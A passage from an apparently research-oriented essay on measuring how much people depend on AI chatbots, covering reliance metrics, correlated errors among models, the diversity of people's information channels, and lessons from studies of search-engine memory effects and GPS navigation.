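| Wrong at first, AI wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 6/9 = 0.67 | 24/24 = 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Right final answers | 32 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

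The other patient has a perfect score for relative AI reliance and zero for relative self-reliance. Someone who never changed an answer would have the reverse. The final scores, 32 and 30, differ by only two points, although one person catches half of the AI's mistakes and the other catches none.

Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance because a change to the AI can raise one and lower the other. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. When the AI highlighted the words behind its opinion, relative AI reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.39, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same (0.72 and 0.69). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples also raised relative AI reliance but lowered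 relative self-reliance.

Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at first, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues also leave out cases that matter a great deal for epistemic independence, in which someone starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and still finds the right answer. If the other patient doubted the AI on one of those eight questions and phoned a pharmacist, he would be doing what the nurse does from memory, but neither measure would register it. His relative self-reliance is also calculated from only two questions. It is therefore worth reporting the share of all planted errors that people got right in the end, which is five of ten for the nurse and none of ten for him.

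*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, ten used an older one that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person's first answer was, and two tested whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse. The review also lists a formula for overreliance that divides by all the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. The other patient gave up both of his right answers when the AI was wrong, but this formula puts his overreliance at 2/26, or 8%, because he and the AI disagreed 26 times.

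### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial response was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong responses. Participants said that explanations, sources and contradictions affected how much they relied on ChatGPT.

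The researchers then tested these features in a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

| What Theta's answer included | Theta right | Theta wrong |
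|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but even with the best version, people were wrong on 68% of the questions that Theta got wrong. A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also found that explanations did not help people reject bad advice. People overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

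The version that helps people catch the most errors isn't always the one that helps them get the most answers right. If people treated an AI that was right 95% of the time as they treated Theta, they would get about 77% of questions right with explanations and sources, and 71% with sources alone. A company that looked only at the accuracy of users' final answers would add the explanations, and its users would catch fewer mistakes.

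Contradictions in the explanations also seemed to help people catch wrong answers. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta said yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is only about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, and they were for different questions from the others, so those questions may have been easier.

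### Chatbots that organizations provide

Many people use AI through an organization's chatbot, such as a hospital's or an airline's. They are trying to get something done and may assume that the organization has checked the answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 earlier studies for evidence about such users. Studies of real organizational chatbots are rare, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as AI-assisted search.

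Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (realizing that an answer may need checking), verification, and reliance. They also distinguish attempting a check from succeeding at it. By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when an intervention made people rely less on wrong answers, researchers often could not tell whether people had found the mistakes or had just become warier. A test that plants errors and logs what people do could distinguish these two outcomes.

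General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail looked more promising and improved error detection in three kinds of task.

None of the studies compared topics within one experiment, so we don't know whether people check answers about medicine more carefully than answers about opening hours. Researchers could test this by giving the same people answers about drug doses and film trivia, with errors planted in both.

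### Too many errors

Theta was wrong half the time. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews they showed participants so that it was wrong on half of them. People who ask a chatbot everyday questions probably see far fewer mistakes. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, a problem pilots have with reliable automation. Tests with many errors therefore probably overstate how well people catch them in everyday use.

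If a test is putting people on guard, they will catch more errors toward the end and also reject more correct answers. How quickly this happens depends on whether they learn that the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with AI assistants that were always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When people were told the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Researchers should therefore withhold the correct answers until the end, but participants who know the subject well enough to notice the errors themselves can still become more guarded.

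A better remedy is to show each person very few errors and recruit more people. If 300 people each see 30 answers with one planted error, and 30% of them catch it, the margin of error is about five percentage points. That is precise enough for a group, though a single error gives almost no information about any one person. Researchers can also randomly assign groups to see different shares of wrong answers and measure how much the catch rate falls as errors become rarer.

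Participants still need to know that the AI may be wrong before they agree to take part. Judging by the studies of general warnings, saying so in the consent form probably won't change the results much.

### No first answer

Like the weight of advice, the two standard measures require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. People who ask a chatbot often don't have one yet, and having to give one may make them think harder than they would outside the study.

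Kim and colleagues did not record people's answers before they saw the AI's, though, so it is hard to say what the AI changed. When Theta gave an answer with no explanation or sources, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong (78%) than if it was right (67%). The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants would probably have picked the wrong answer without the AI.

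A control group without AI avoids this problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer, and the AI was almost always wrong.

In the experiment that also measured confidence, people without AI were right 28% of the time and declined to answer 17% of the time. People who could consult the AI were right 10% of the time and declined only 1% of the time. Their average confidence was 76, compared with 30 for people without AI. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones raised the AI group's accuracy to 17%, but people without AI reached 33% under the same rules. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as a search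 summary does, and people almost never answered "I don't know" there either.

The comparison shows how much wrong answers harmed the group, but it can't show which people would have known better. Researchers who want to use relative self-reliance therefore still need people's first answers, given before they see the AI's. They could ask a random half of the participants for a first answer and check whether that half catches more errors than the other half.

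### Suspicion that looks like good judgment

Someone who rejects everything an AI tells them will catch every planted error. It shows in the data as high relative self-reliance with low relative AI reliance, and as frequent rejection of correct answers. Researchers can separate suspicion from judgment with a measure called sensitivity, or $d'$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, $F$ is the share of right answers that they reject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A person who rejects 60% of wrong answers scores 0 if they also reject 60% of right answers, and 1.53 if they reject only 10% of right answers. The experts who rated teaching videos would score about 1.13 as a group.

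The formula breaks down when someone rejects none or all of the answers, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers. But with ten wrong answers and 30 right ones, this gives the other patient a score of 0.45, although he accepted every answer. Researchers should also publish the raw counts.

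In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate mistakes that come from following the AI too often or too rarely from mistakes that come from following it in the wrong cases. The nurse initially disagreed with the AI 16 times and switched to its answer eight times. If she had enough information to settle every disagreement, she should have switched nine times, so she followed the AI about as often as she should have. She still got five of the 16 wrong. With only eight switches, she would have got one wrong even if she had chosen perfectly, so the other four mistakes came from choosing the wrong cases to switch in.

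The other patient lost two right answers by following the AI too often. A warning to be more careful might help him if he had some way to look things up. It would not help the nurse and could make her reject more good advice.

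## Measuring the diversity of people's information channels

Doubting a chatbot's answer helps a patient only if he can take his question somewhere else. At home, people mostly turn to channels they already use, so researchers need to know which channels people use and how much they use each one.

### Recording an information repertoire

Audience researchers call the set of channels a person regularly uses for information an information repertoire. Hasebrink and Hepp (2016), in *How to research cross-media practices?*, argue that researchers should start from the person instead of the medium, include everything the person regularly uses, and look at how the parts relate to each other. A broadcaster's audience figures show how many people watch its news, but not whether those people have any other source.

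The simplest way to record a repertoire is a survey in which people tick channels on a list. Open questions take longer but can reveal channels the researchers did not think of. In a German pilot study that Hasebrink and Hepp describe, five people in their twenties kept a diary for a week, noting the time, medium, product, topic and situation whenever they used media. In an interview, they then wrote each medium on a card, placed the cards on rings around the word "Me" according to how much each mattered to them, and divided tokens among the cards to show how much time they spent on each.

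For one participant, the time she spent on each medium did not fully match how much it mattered to her, so researchers have to decide what a "share" of a repertoire means. A patient might spend hours with a chatbot and 20 minutes a year with a cardiologist, but believe the cardiologist if the two disagreed. It would be sensible to ask people where they took each of their last 20 health questions and, separately, whom they would believe if two sources disagreed.

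Survey answers can also hide where information comes from. In 2011 the Hans-Bredow-Institut (2012), a German media research institute, asked 1,007 people by phone what mattered most for forming their political opinions. The television news program Tagesschau came first and Google second, although Google offered no political content of its own. People who answer "ChatGPT" today likewise leave out the sources behind it. Hasebrink, Schmidt and colleagues designed the survey, described in *Informationsrepertoires der deutschen Bevölkerung*, to run regularly to track media diversity over time.

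Because browser logs miss offline channels such as television and leaflets, researchers who use them should add a one-week diary.

### The concentration index

Suppose someone took ten of her last 20 health questions to a chatbot, five to a pharmacist and five to a charity's website. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares:

$$C = 0.5^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.375$$

This is the chance that two questions picked at random from her list (allowing the same one twice) went to the same channel. The effective number of channels is its inverse:

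$$N = \frac{1}{C} = \frac{1}{0.375} \approx 2.7$$

If she had used the three channels equally, $N$ would be 3. If she had taken 18 questions to the chatbot and one to each of the others, $N$ would be only 1.2, although a simple count of channels would still be 3.

Economists call the same measure the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and regulators use it to judge mergers. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) applied it to news websites in 77 countries. The UK has 215 identified owners of news sites and Türkiye has 26, but the effective number of owners is only about 5.3 in the UK and about 7.4 in Türkiye, because the BBC alone accounts for 40% of the UK traffic in the data. Concentration was also typically 1.3 times higher when Carragher treated outlets with the same owner as one. Someone who reads three newspapers from one company may therefore have a less varied repertoire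 than the number of titles suggests.

Researchers should calculate the index for each person before averaging. A town split evenly between people who ask only a chatbot and people who ask only a doctor has two effective channels as a whole, but each resident has only one.

### Channels that share their mistakes

The main weakness of the effective number of channels is that it assumes the channels are independent. A person who splits her questions evenly among five chatbots scores 5, even if the chatbots all make the same mistakes. Goldman's analysis of agreement implies that such chatbots add little to one another.

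A correction comes from the mathematics of averaging. Suppose a person averages the estimates of $n$ channels. Each channel's errors have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two channels have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\,r)}{n}$$

With $k$ independent channels it would be $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent channels that would be just as good:

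$$k = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Five channels with $r = 0.8$ therefore count as $5/4.2$, or about 1.2, independent channels. Adding more channels with the same correlation barely raises the count, and even a thousand would count as less than 1.25. When $r$ is 0, the formula gives $n$.

Few people literally average their sources, so $k$ is only a rough guide to how much another channel could tell them. The correlation $r$ has to be between the channels' errors, not their answers, because two good encyclopedias agree on most things by both being right, and that agreement doesn't make them a single source.

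The formula can be extended to channels that a person uses unequally. If $s_i$ is the share of channel $i$ and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the errors of channels $i$ and $j$ (1 for a channel with itself), then

$$k = \frac{1}{\sum_i \sum_j s_i\, s_j\, r_{ij}}$$

Two people who each split their questions 50%, 25% and 25% across three channels both have 2.7 effective channels before the correction for correlated errors. If one uses three chatbots whose errors correlate at 0.8, his corrected number is 1.1. If the other uses a chatbot, a pharmacist and a charity's website, and their errors correlate at only 0.1, which is a guess, her corrected number is 2.3. If the pharmacist and the charity both got their answers from the chatbot, her number would fall to 1.

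### How alike chatbots' errors are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) estimates $r$ for AI models by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Using the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would count as between 1.9 and 2.5.

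The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models share flaws. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both are off by 50 points in the same direction, though neither reasoned badly. The models are also old and could not search the web.

Questions with numerical answers avoid the problem with yes-or-no events. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities correlated at 0.83, or at 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not detectably more alike within model families than between them, so switching to another company's model may not help much. On one set of questions, averaging all 15 models' answers did not reduce the error at all, though it would have cut the error by a factor of nearly four if the models' errors had been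 independent.

Researchers can use multiple-choice tests to check whether models choose the same wrong option. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models had more similar errors. If that pattern holds, people who compare chatbots will see fewer mistakes as the chatbots improve, but the chatbots will give the same wrong answer in a larger share of the remaining mistakes, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

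Researchers cannot calculate $r$ for questions that have no correct answer, so they can measure only agreement. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how five chatbot configurations, three of them versions of Claude, rated 40 presidential actions twice a day for a month. When two models rated the same action on the same day, one rating was positive and the other negative in only about 4% of cases. Someone who consults several chatbots about a president may therefore think they are getting several different opinions when the chatbots mostly agree.

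### Different sources, similar answers

Chatbots' sources overlap much less than their errors do. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini. On average, any two of these systems had only 11% to 18% of their combined pages in common, although Google makes all three. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, found even less overlap among ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. In 85% of comparisons, two systems answering the same question cited none of the same pages. Tannenbaum works for a company that monitors AI citations and used only 15 questions, all about commercial software.

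Using these low figures as $r$ would be a mistake, because different pages can carry the same information. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, put the same questions in Chinese to Google and to Baidu, China's main search engine. Of all the websites that appeared in either set of AI summaries, only 3% appeared in both. Yet when they compared the meaning of the summaries from Baidu, Google in Chinese and Google in English, the median similarity for each pair was between 0.70 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 is identical. These scores do not show that the facts matched, because a score can be high even when one answer gives the wrong dose.

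Overlap also depends on whether researchers compare articles or outlets, since two chatbots may cite different articles from the same newspaper. Carragher compared how often AI systems cited each news outlet in a country, and the rankings of any two systems typically correlated at 0.65. A shared tendency to cite popular outlets would by itself have produced a correlation of about 0.26. AI citations were also 1.2 to 2.1 times as concentrated as the outlets' web traffic, depending on the system. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because an answer can cite only a few sources.

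IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a think tank's analysis of 100 UK news queries, found that the Guardian was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's, while neither chatbot used the BBC. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of queries. A ChatGPT user who added Gemini would mostly get more of the Guardian, but adding ordinary Google searches would also give them the BBC. IPPR attributes the differences partly to licensing deals and partly to the BBC's attempts to block AI companies.

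Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, calculated the concentration index from IPPR's figures. All four AI tools scored far higher than search engines, social media or direct visits to news sites did in UK data from 2017. Nielsen warns that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 figures mostly come from tracking real people and the 2026 figures come from test questions.

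Researchers who record a person's repertoire should therefore also record where each channel gets its information. They can note which outlets a chatbot cited when answering that person's questions, or ask a pharmacist what she looked up and where.

### Whether chatbots add to repertoires or replace them

A chatbot can add to the channels someone gets information from or replace some of them. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% named AI as their main source. Use was higher among people who already follow news closely, at 18% of "news lovers" compared with 7% of those who get news just once a day.

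These figures fit the view that chatbots add to people's other news sources better than the view that they replace them. If chatbots were pushing out other channels, more of their users would probably call them their main source, and use would be less concentrated among people with many other sources. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Reuters Institute's report, gives a reason for this pattern in the institute's podcast episode *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026). People have to open a chatbot and type a question, so those who do it for news tend to be interested in news already. About a third of users also said they used chatbots to compile stories from different outlets.

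The 1% is a share of everyone, though. If the people who gave that answer all use chatbots weekly, about one in ten weekly users rely on AI as their main source of news.

A survey that questions people only once also can't show what they have given up. A news lover who now reads four newspapers and asks a chatbot may have read seven last year. Researchers would need to follow the same people for several years to see such changes. Someone who has stopped following the news may ask a chatbot about an election without thinking of it as news, and so may not report it. The survey questions also covered only standalone chatbots, so they would miss a person who now reads Google's AI summary instead of opening two websites.

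*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, but only for months and only online. It used browsing records from a large US panel to compare 4,394 people who began using AI regularly between August 2023 and January 2024 with people who hadn't yet started. After starting, people visited more distinct websites each week, not counting search engines and AI sites. The increase shrank over the following three months but did not disappear. Their search engine use rose briefly, then declined.

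This is evidence against the simplest version of replacement, but Gholami and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase. People may start using a chatbot when they have a big task, such as planning a move, that would have sent them to many websites anyway. The count of websites also includes shops and games, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more places to check a medical claim.

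They also recorded the browsing of 308 people in detail in 2025, 187 of whom used AI. AI users visited an average of 21 websites in sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine, 17 in sessions with only a search engine, and about six in sessions with only a chatbot. The chatbot-only sessions were also shorter, and they were not significantly narrower than search-only sessions once the researchers accounted for length and for differences between people.

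In the draft, the sites people visited after querying a chatbot were about as concentrated as those they visited after searching. In the first five minutes, the concentration index was 0.639 after chatbot queries and 0.644 after the same people's searches. Over the whole session, it was slightly higher for chatbots, at 0.634 compared with 0.630. All four figures are equivalent to about 1.6 effective destinations. The abstract's description of traffic from AI as "no more concentrated" than traffic from search fits these numbers better than the introduction's "systematically less concentrated". A note to the results refers to shares of categories, while the formula uses shares of websites, so it is unclear whether two news sites would count as one destination or two.

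Gholami and colleagues measured where people went after using AI, whereas Carragher measured what AI systems cited. Both results can hold because people often go on to sites that the AI never mentioned. The sites people visit matter more for measuring their repertoire of sources, but if people start visiting only what chatbots cite, their repertoires would become as concentrated as the citations Carragher measured.

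### Diversity is not accuracy

One criticism of diversity scores is that adding poor channels raises them. A patient who takes every health question to a good doctor has one effective channel. If he instead divides his questions evenly among the doctor and four websites that sell miracle diets, he has five.

Correcting for correlation doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, because four unrelated websites that publish nonsense may make unrelated errors. The formula assumes that every channel's errors are equally large. If the websites' errors are independent but typically five times as large as the doctor's, averaging all five channels gives errors about twice as large as the doctor's alone, but the corrected score is still 5.

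Consulting more chatbots can also make answers less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority often chose the wrong answer. A law student who knew which model was best would have done better using it alone. Grossman and colleagues also found that AI search used less credible sources than ordinary search on sensitive subjects such as politics, so adding an AI channel can widen a person's information repertoire while lowering its quality.

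A low diversity score can also reflect a good choice. The BBC's large share makes the UK's news market look concentrated, but people may use the BBC because they trust it. A reader who replaced it with five gossip sites would score higher without being better informed.

The objection rules out diversity as a measure of how well informed people are. It is weaker against using diversity to measure whether people could replace a channel that fails. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Voting did not bring out those answers, but a disagreement between two sources can alert a reader to check, provided the reader has a way to settle it, such as reading the statute.

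Researchers can meet much of the objection by counting only channels that are good enough. They could ask each channel in a person's repertoire, including the pharmacist, the same questions with known answers, and leave out any channel that does badly. The patient with the four miracle-diet websites would then be back to one channel. Publishing the score with and without the poor channels would also be worthwhile, because a large gap would identify people who consult many sources but have few they could safely fall back on.

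## What studies of search engines and satellite navigation show about measuring dependence

When their other channels fail, people have to rely on their own memory and skills. Before chatbots existed, psychologists tried to measure whether search engines were weakening people's memory and whether satellite navigation was weakening their ability to find their way. Later work cast doubt on some of the best-known results, often because of how researchers had measured the effects. Tests of dependence on AI could easily repeat these mistakes.

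### Whether hard questions bring computers to mind

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published *Google Effects on Memory* in the journal Science in 2011, and by late 2020 it had about 1,300 citations. Their four experiments tested the claims that people who are stuck on a question automatically think of computers, and that people remember less when they expect to be able to look the information up again. Only the second claim has held up well.

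Sparrow, Liu and Wegner tested whether hard questions bring computers to mind. They asked people easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons, then showed them words in red or blue. Participants pressed a key for each word's color as fast as they could while holding a six-digit number in memory. A word already on someone's mind should distract them and slow their response. People responded more slowly to words like "Google" than to unrelated words, especially after hard questions.

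Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated this experiment and 20 others. For this one, they tested 234 people, more than three times as many as in the original, and found no significant effect. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the difference was in the original direction but could easily have arisen by chance ($p = 0.26$ after the first round and 0.45 with all the data).

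Sparrow objected that the replication differed from the original. Camerer and colleagues had asked for the materials but did not get them, so they had to guess some details. They showed each word several times and gave people one number to remember for a whole block of words instead of a new number for each word. Sparrow also thought that the computer words from the original 2006 experiment, such as "Altavista" and "Netscape", were obsolete.

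*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports a Berlin team's repeat of the experiment, designed with these objections in mind. The team chose newer words, such as "WhatsApp" and "hotspot", checked that people associated them with the internet, and showed each word only once. In the 89 people they analyzed, the results were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Most participants said they would normally look up a hard question online, but even they showed no effect.

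The Berlin team also found problems in the original paper. It was unclear whether 46 or 69 people took part. The main result came from only four words (Google, Yahoo, Target and Nike), and each person saw each word just once after the easy questions and once after the hard ones. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner did not explain why they picked those four, so they may have chosen them after seeing the data.

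Even a successful replication would have shown little about dependence, because someone can think of Google whenever she is stuck and still have other ways to find an answer, such as a good memory, reference books or a friend who is a doctor.

### Whether people forget what they expect to be saved

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. People remembered fewer statements when they believed the computer would save them than when they believed it would erase them. They remembered where to find the information better than the information itself.

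Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found the same difference between saved and erased information across ten topics of trivia, but only when a practice round had shown people that saving worked reliably. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, people remembered both about equally well. People seem to memorize less when they trust a tool to store the information, which is a sensible way to use a limited memory.

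Saving information can free people to learn something else. In three experiments by Storm and Stone, summarized by the Association for Psychological Science, people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better, but not when saving was unreliable.

Other experiments have found that people remember information less well when they store it outside their heads. In *Digital amnesia* (2026), people remembered works of art substantially worse after taking screenshots of them than after only looking at them. In one of the experiments in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025), people with written lists could produce nearly 20 words on average. In a later test from memory, those who had stored the words in a list did worse than those who had not by 2.4 standard deviations. This is a very large difference, though the experiment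 had only 40 participants.

These effects may not be specific to the internet. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's study did not involve the internet, that writing the trivia in notebooks might have had the same effect, and that the study provided no evidence of irreversible change. The worry is also much older than computers. *The cost of saving* (2025) cites Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will weaken memory.

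The evidence is weaker that people remember where information is stored better than they remember the information itself. In *Internet use, users, and cognition* (Nagam, 2023), 22 middle-school pupils recalled 31% of trivia statements and 35% of the folders that supposedly contained them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The order of the questions mattered more. When Nagam asked for the statement first, pupils recalled only the statement in 29% of cases and only the folder in 16%. When he asked for the folder first, the figures were 11% and 33%. A researcher who used only one order could have concluded that pupils recall statements better than folders, or the reverse, depending on the order. A test that asks people for both a medical fact and its source would need to vary the order too.

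### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines many studies, which should make it more reliable than any one of them. The meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants in total, and found a moderate average effect. But individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and the comparisons measured very different things.

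Gong and Yang sorted the studies into five types, including studies of behavior, brain activity and people's confidence in their own intelligence and memory. Remembering less after using the internet and feeling cleverer after using it therefore both count as a "Google effect". The average effect was 0.91 for confidence and 0.39 for behavior. The articles they drew on also include a comparison of reading on screen and on paper, and a trial of video analysis in physics lessons. The average of such a mixture is a poor measure of how much memory people lose.

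Some of the detailed conclusions are also doubtful. Gong and Yang write that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers, but they did not include device in their analysis of what made effects larger or smaller. They also conclude that North Americans are more susceptible than people elsewhere, but they coded the data so that positive numbers mean a stronger Google effect, and their estimate for North America is negative (−1.04). They left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect.

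*Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) contains two meta-analyses of how people do on memory tasks when they can use an aid, such as a written note. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. The aid helped more when researchers required people to use it than when people could choose. An experiment that requires everyone to use a chatbot may therefore overstate how much chatbots help in everyday life.

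Offloading also narrowed the differences between people. This helps those with poor memories, but it makes aided performance a bad guide to who could manage alone, as the two patients' nearly equal scores on the diet questions showed.

### Drivers who use satellite navigation

Getting lost without a navigation device is closer to losing an ability than forgetting a piece of trivia is. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) studied 50 young adults who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They used interviews to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested the participants without GPS in two virtual mazes.

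One maze had 12 paths leading out from a center, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. People saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object was a bit to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left when they saw the pyramids would often go wrong.

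Drivers with more hours of GPS use did somewhat worse the first time they saw the new pairs. The correlation was −0.22, so GPS use accounts for only about 5% of the variation in scores. In the other maze, these drivers noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew less accurate maps (−0.22). Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of navigation, and nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant. That is more than chance would usually produce, but many of the measures overlap, so the nine correlations are not separate pieces of evidence.

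About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for another test. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, such as map drawing (correlation −0.52). On the maze with the new pairs, the correlation was −0.68 for the second attempt but 0.05 for the first. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a small group.

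An alternative explanation is that people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more. To rule this out, Dahmani and Bohbot showed that people who rated their own sense of direction as poor had not used GPS for more hours. But these ratings were a bad measure of ability, because they were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse with the new pairs. The analysis of the 13 returning drivers was a better safeguard because it took their earlier scores into account, but 13 people are too few to settle the question.

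Hours of use may also be a poor measure of dependence. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, surveyed 249 people in two preregistered studies and found that they used GPS most often to estimate travel times and traffic. A commuter may leave it on every day for the traffic reports while driving a route she already knows. People also used GPS less in familiar places, whatever their navigation ability.

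In the second study, Topete and colleagues also tested how well people learned the layout of a new virtual environment. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse. They say GPS could weaken people's navigation, weak navigators could rely on it more, or both. Someone who lacks confidence might use GPS, get less practice, and become even less confident.

### How large the cost is

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. The table shows the average correlations with GPS use and a plausible range for each true value.

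| Ability | Correlation with GPS use | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge (such as pointing to places or drawing a map) | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding (such as reaching a destination efficiently) | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

A correlation of −0.18 is small. If researchers split people into heavier and lighter GPS users, about 44% of the heavier users would have above-average knowledge of their surroundings, compared with 56% of the lighter users. The correlation also comes partly from surveys, in which people may have chosen GPS because they were weak navigators. Of the six experiments that compared the environmental knowledge of a group given GPS with that of another group, two found that the GPS group did worse, two found that it did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. In one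 of the experiments where the GPS group did better, people could still use GPS during the test.

The wayfinding result does not show that people can find their way without GPS. In eight of the nine experiments, researchers measured performance while people were using it. The ninth tested people before and after three months of using glasses with built-in GPS for about three hours a week, and found no effect. The plausible range also includes considerable benefit or harm.

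The evidence supports modest and selective losses from relying on these tools. People remember less of what they trust a tool to keep, and GPS users tend to know their surroundings slightly less well. The memory effect is better established, because experimenters can produce it by changing what people expect. It is still unclear how much of the navigation gap GPS causes, whether practice would close it, and how well people who have used GPS for decades would find their way without it.

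It is also unclear how far these results apply to chatbots, whose mistakes are often harder to notice than a wrong turn. Dependence on chatbots could therefore do more harm, but studies of trivia and mazes can't show whether it does.

### Rules for measuring dependence on AI

Tests of dependence should include new questions as well as old ones. A patient who can't remember the maximum dose a chatbot gave him last week may only have stopped storing it, like the people who forgot saved trivia. If he can find the dose in a leaflet he has never seen, he has lost little. Researchers could also tell a random half of the participants in advance that they will have no AI in the test. If only the warned participants remember the answers, people can still learn the material but normally choose not to. If even the warned participants do badly on questions that nonusers can answer, they are more likely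 to lack the ability.

**Researchers should test the same people before and after.** Suppose they give people a navigation test without GPS and score it out of 100. The invented scores below show why one test is not enough.

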